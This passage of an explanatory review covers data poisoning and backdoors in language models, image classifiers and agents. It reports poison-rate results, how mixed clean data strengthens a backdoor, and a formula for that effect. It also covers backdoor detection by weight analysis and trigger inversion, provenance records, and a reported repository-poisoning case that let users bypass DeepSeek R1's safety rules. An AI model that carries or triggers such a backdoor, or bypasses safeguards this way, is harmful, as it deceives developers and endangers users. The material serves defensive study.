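Lower poison rates had much less effect. In single runs with the largest model and the artificial trigger, the final success rate was 0.8% at a poison rate of 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The second figure is probably higher only by chance.

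The two studies' results may differ because clean training mostly corrects behaviour that its examples cover. Safety data contains many harmful requests with proper refusals, while nothing in the clean agent data contradicted the planted rule. This explanation is simpler than supposing that safety training removes harmful answers but not harmful commands. The studies also differed in model size. The agent backdoor grew stronger in larger models, so a larger model might also keep the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues' models lost.

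Because developers cannot guarantee clean data, the researchers consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. A developer can restrict the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment, and require a person to approve risky actions. These measures can stop the harmful command even if nobody knows about the trigger.

### Clean data that makes poison stronger

Clean data can also help the attacker if the developer mixes it with the poison instead of training on it afterwards. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had been instructed to answer in German when it wrote the lists, and every request for a list came from a user with the same name. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them never answered in German.

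The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction. With these added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the chosen name appeared, and never otherwise. Extra training time does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German.

In the poisoned data, the task and the name always appear together, so either could be linked to German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so the model learns to link German with the name. Similarly, if a rash appears only in patients who take two drugs together, a doctor cannot tell which drug is responsible. Seeing no rash in patients who take only the first drug suggests that the second is the cause.

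Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for *L*, the share of the planted behaviour that appears when a user mentions the trigger in an ordinary conversation:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* sets how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task, and *c* sets how strongly it resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, so the model links the behaviour to the task unless something prevents it.

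With their illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated examples, for which *q* is 0, leaves it at 3%. The formula fits the general pattern of the results, but the researchers call it a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why enough poison sometimes worked without any clean data.

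The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The classifier classified 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect depends on which clean data is added.

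In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model following instructions to cheat on tests. Mixing in normal answers to similar tasks raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7% when those instructions were present. With ordinary instructions, the share stayed close to the original model's.

This is a problem for a developer who checks a contractor's delivery by training a test model on it alone. The test model may behave normally, and the backdoor may appear only when the developer adds unpoisoned work on the same task from other contractors. Testing the delivery as part of the intended mixture would be safer. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify the source of an example, such as a contractor's standard template, before mixing the data, though they have not tested this.

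In the language experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two small models, using poison they had built for the purpose. It is not known whether the effect occurs in pretraining. The results also don't show that clean data usually helps an attacker. In the experiment with German, replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data left the backdoor's success rate at 0%.

### Testing the finished model

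Organisations that buy or download a model often cannot inspect its training data. TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, developed ways for them to find backdoors in finished models, whether the backdoors came from poisoned data or from direct changes to the weights. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

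Weight analysis means checking a model's weights for unusual statistics without running the model. It is fast and works best when the model is small and the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by working backwards from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, a program might start with a random patch and adjust it until adding the patch to almost any picture produces the label "speed limit". The program repeats this for every label, and if one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

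A trigger found this way does not prove that anyone poisoned the model. Models also learn shortcuts from unpoisoned data, such as labelling an image as a cow because it shows grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger. A buyer may therefore want to reject the model whether or not anyone poisoned it.

Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. The available methods can weaken a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues say that removing it completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem.

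They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Trigger inversion can search without trying them all, but it can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. The trigger may also be a subject or a dialect with no fixed wording. The tester also has to guess what the backdoor does, since a language model has no short list of labels to check.

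Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful sourcing of data, checks on where models came from, filters on a running model's inputs, and continuous monitoring.

### Records of where the data came from

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and what was done to it. For a web document, the developer might record its address, the time of the crawl, a hash of the text, and every filtering or rewriting step. For a label, the record might include the vendor, the worker's account and the delivery date. Both kinds of record should also show which models were trained on the item and when. Banerjee and Aarne want people other than the developer to be able to audit these records.

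With the records, a developer who traces one false answer to a web page can look up everything else from that site and every model trained on it. The records don't show whether an item is poisoned. For example, a comment planted on a respectable blog would be recorded under the blog's address.

How much training a developer must repeat to repair a model depends on when the poison entered. If it entered during post-training, which is relatively short, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat post-training without the suspect data. In pretraining, the order of the data is usually random. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered randomly through a run, the first will appear about 0.4% of the way through on average. Almost every saved copy of the model will have been trained on some poison, so a complete repair means repeating nearly the whole run.

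Records could also show whether poisoning happened at all. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. If they are right, this was a real data-poisoning attack on a major language model in 2025. But DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the text was in it.

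Sometimes the first clue to poisoning is a supplier's security breach rather than the model's behaviour. When Mercor confirmed its breach, its customers had reason to question the data it had delivered. A customer with good records could identify the data that passed through Mercor's systems during the breach and retrain without it, even if no filter could detect any poisoned examples.
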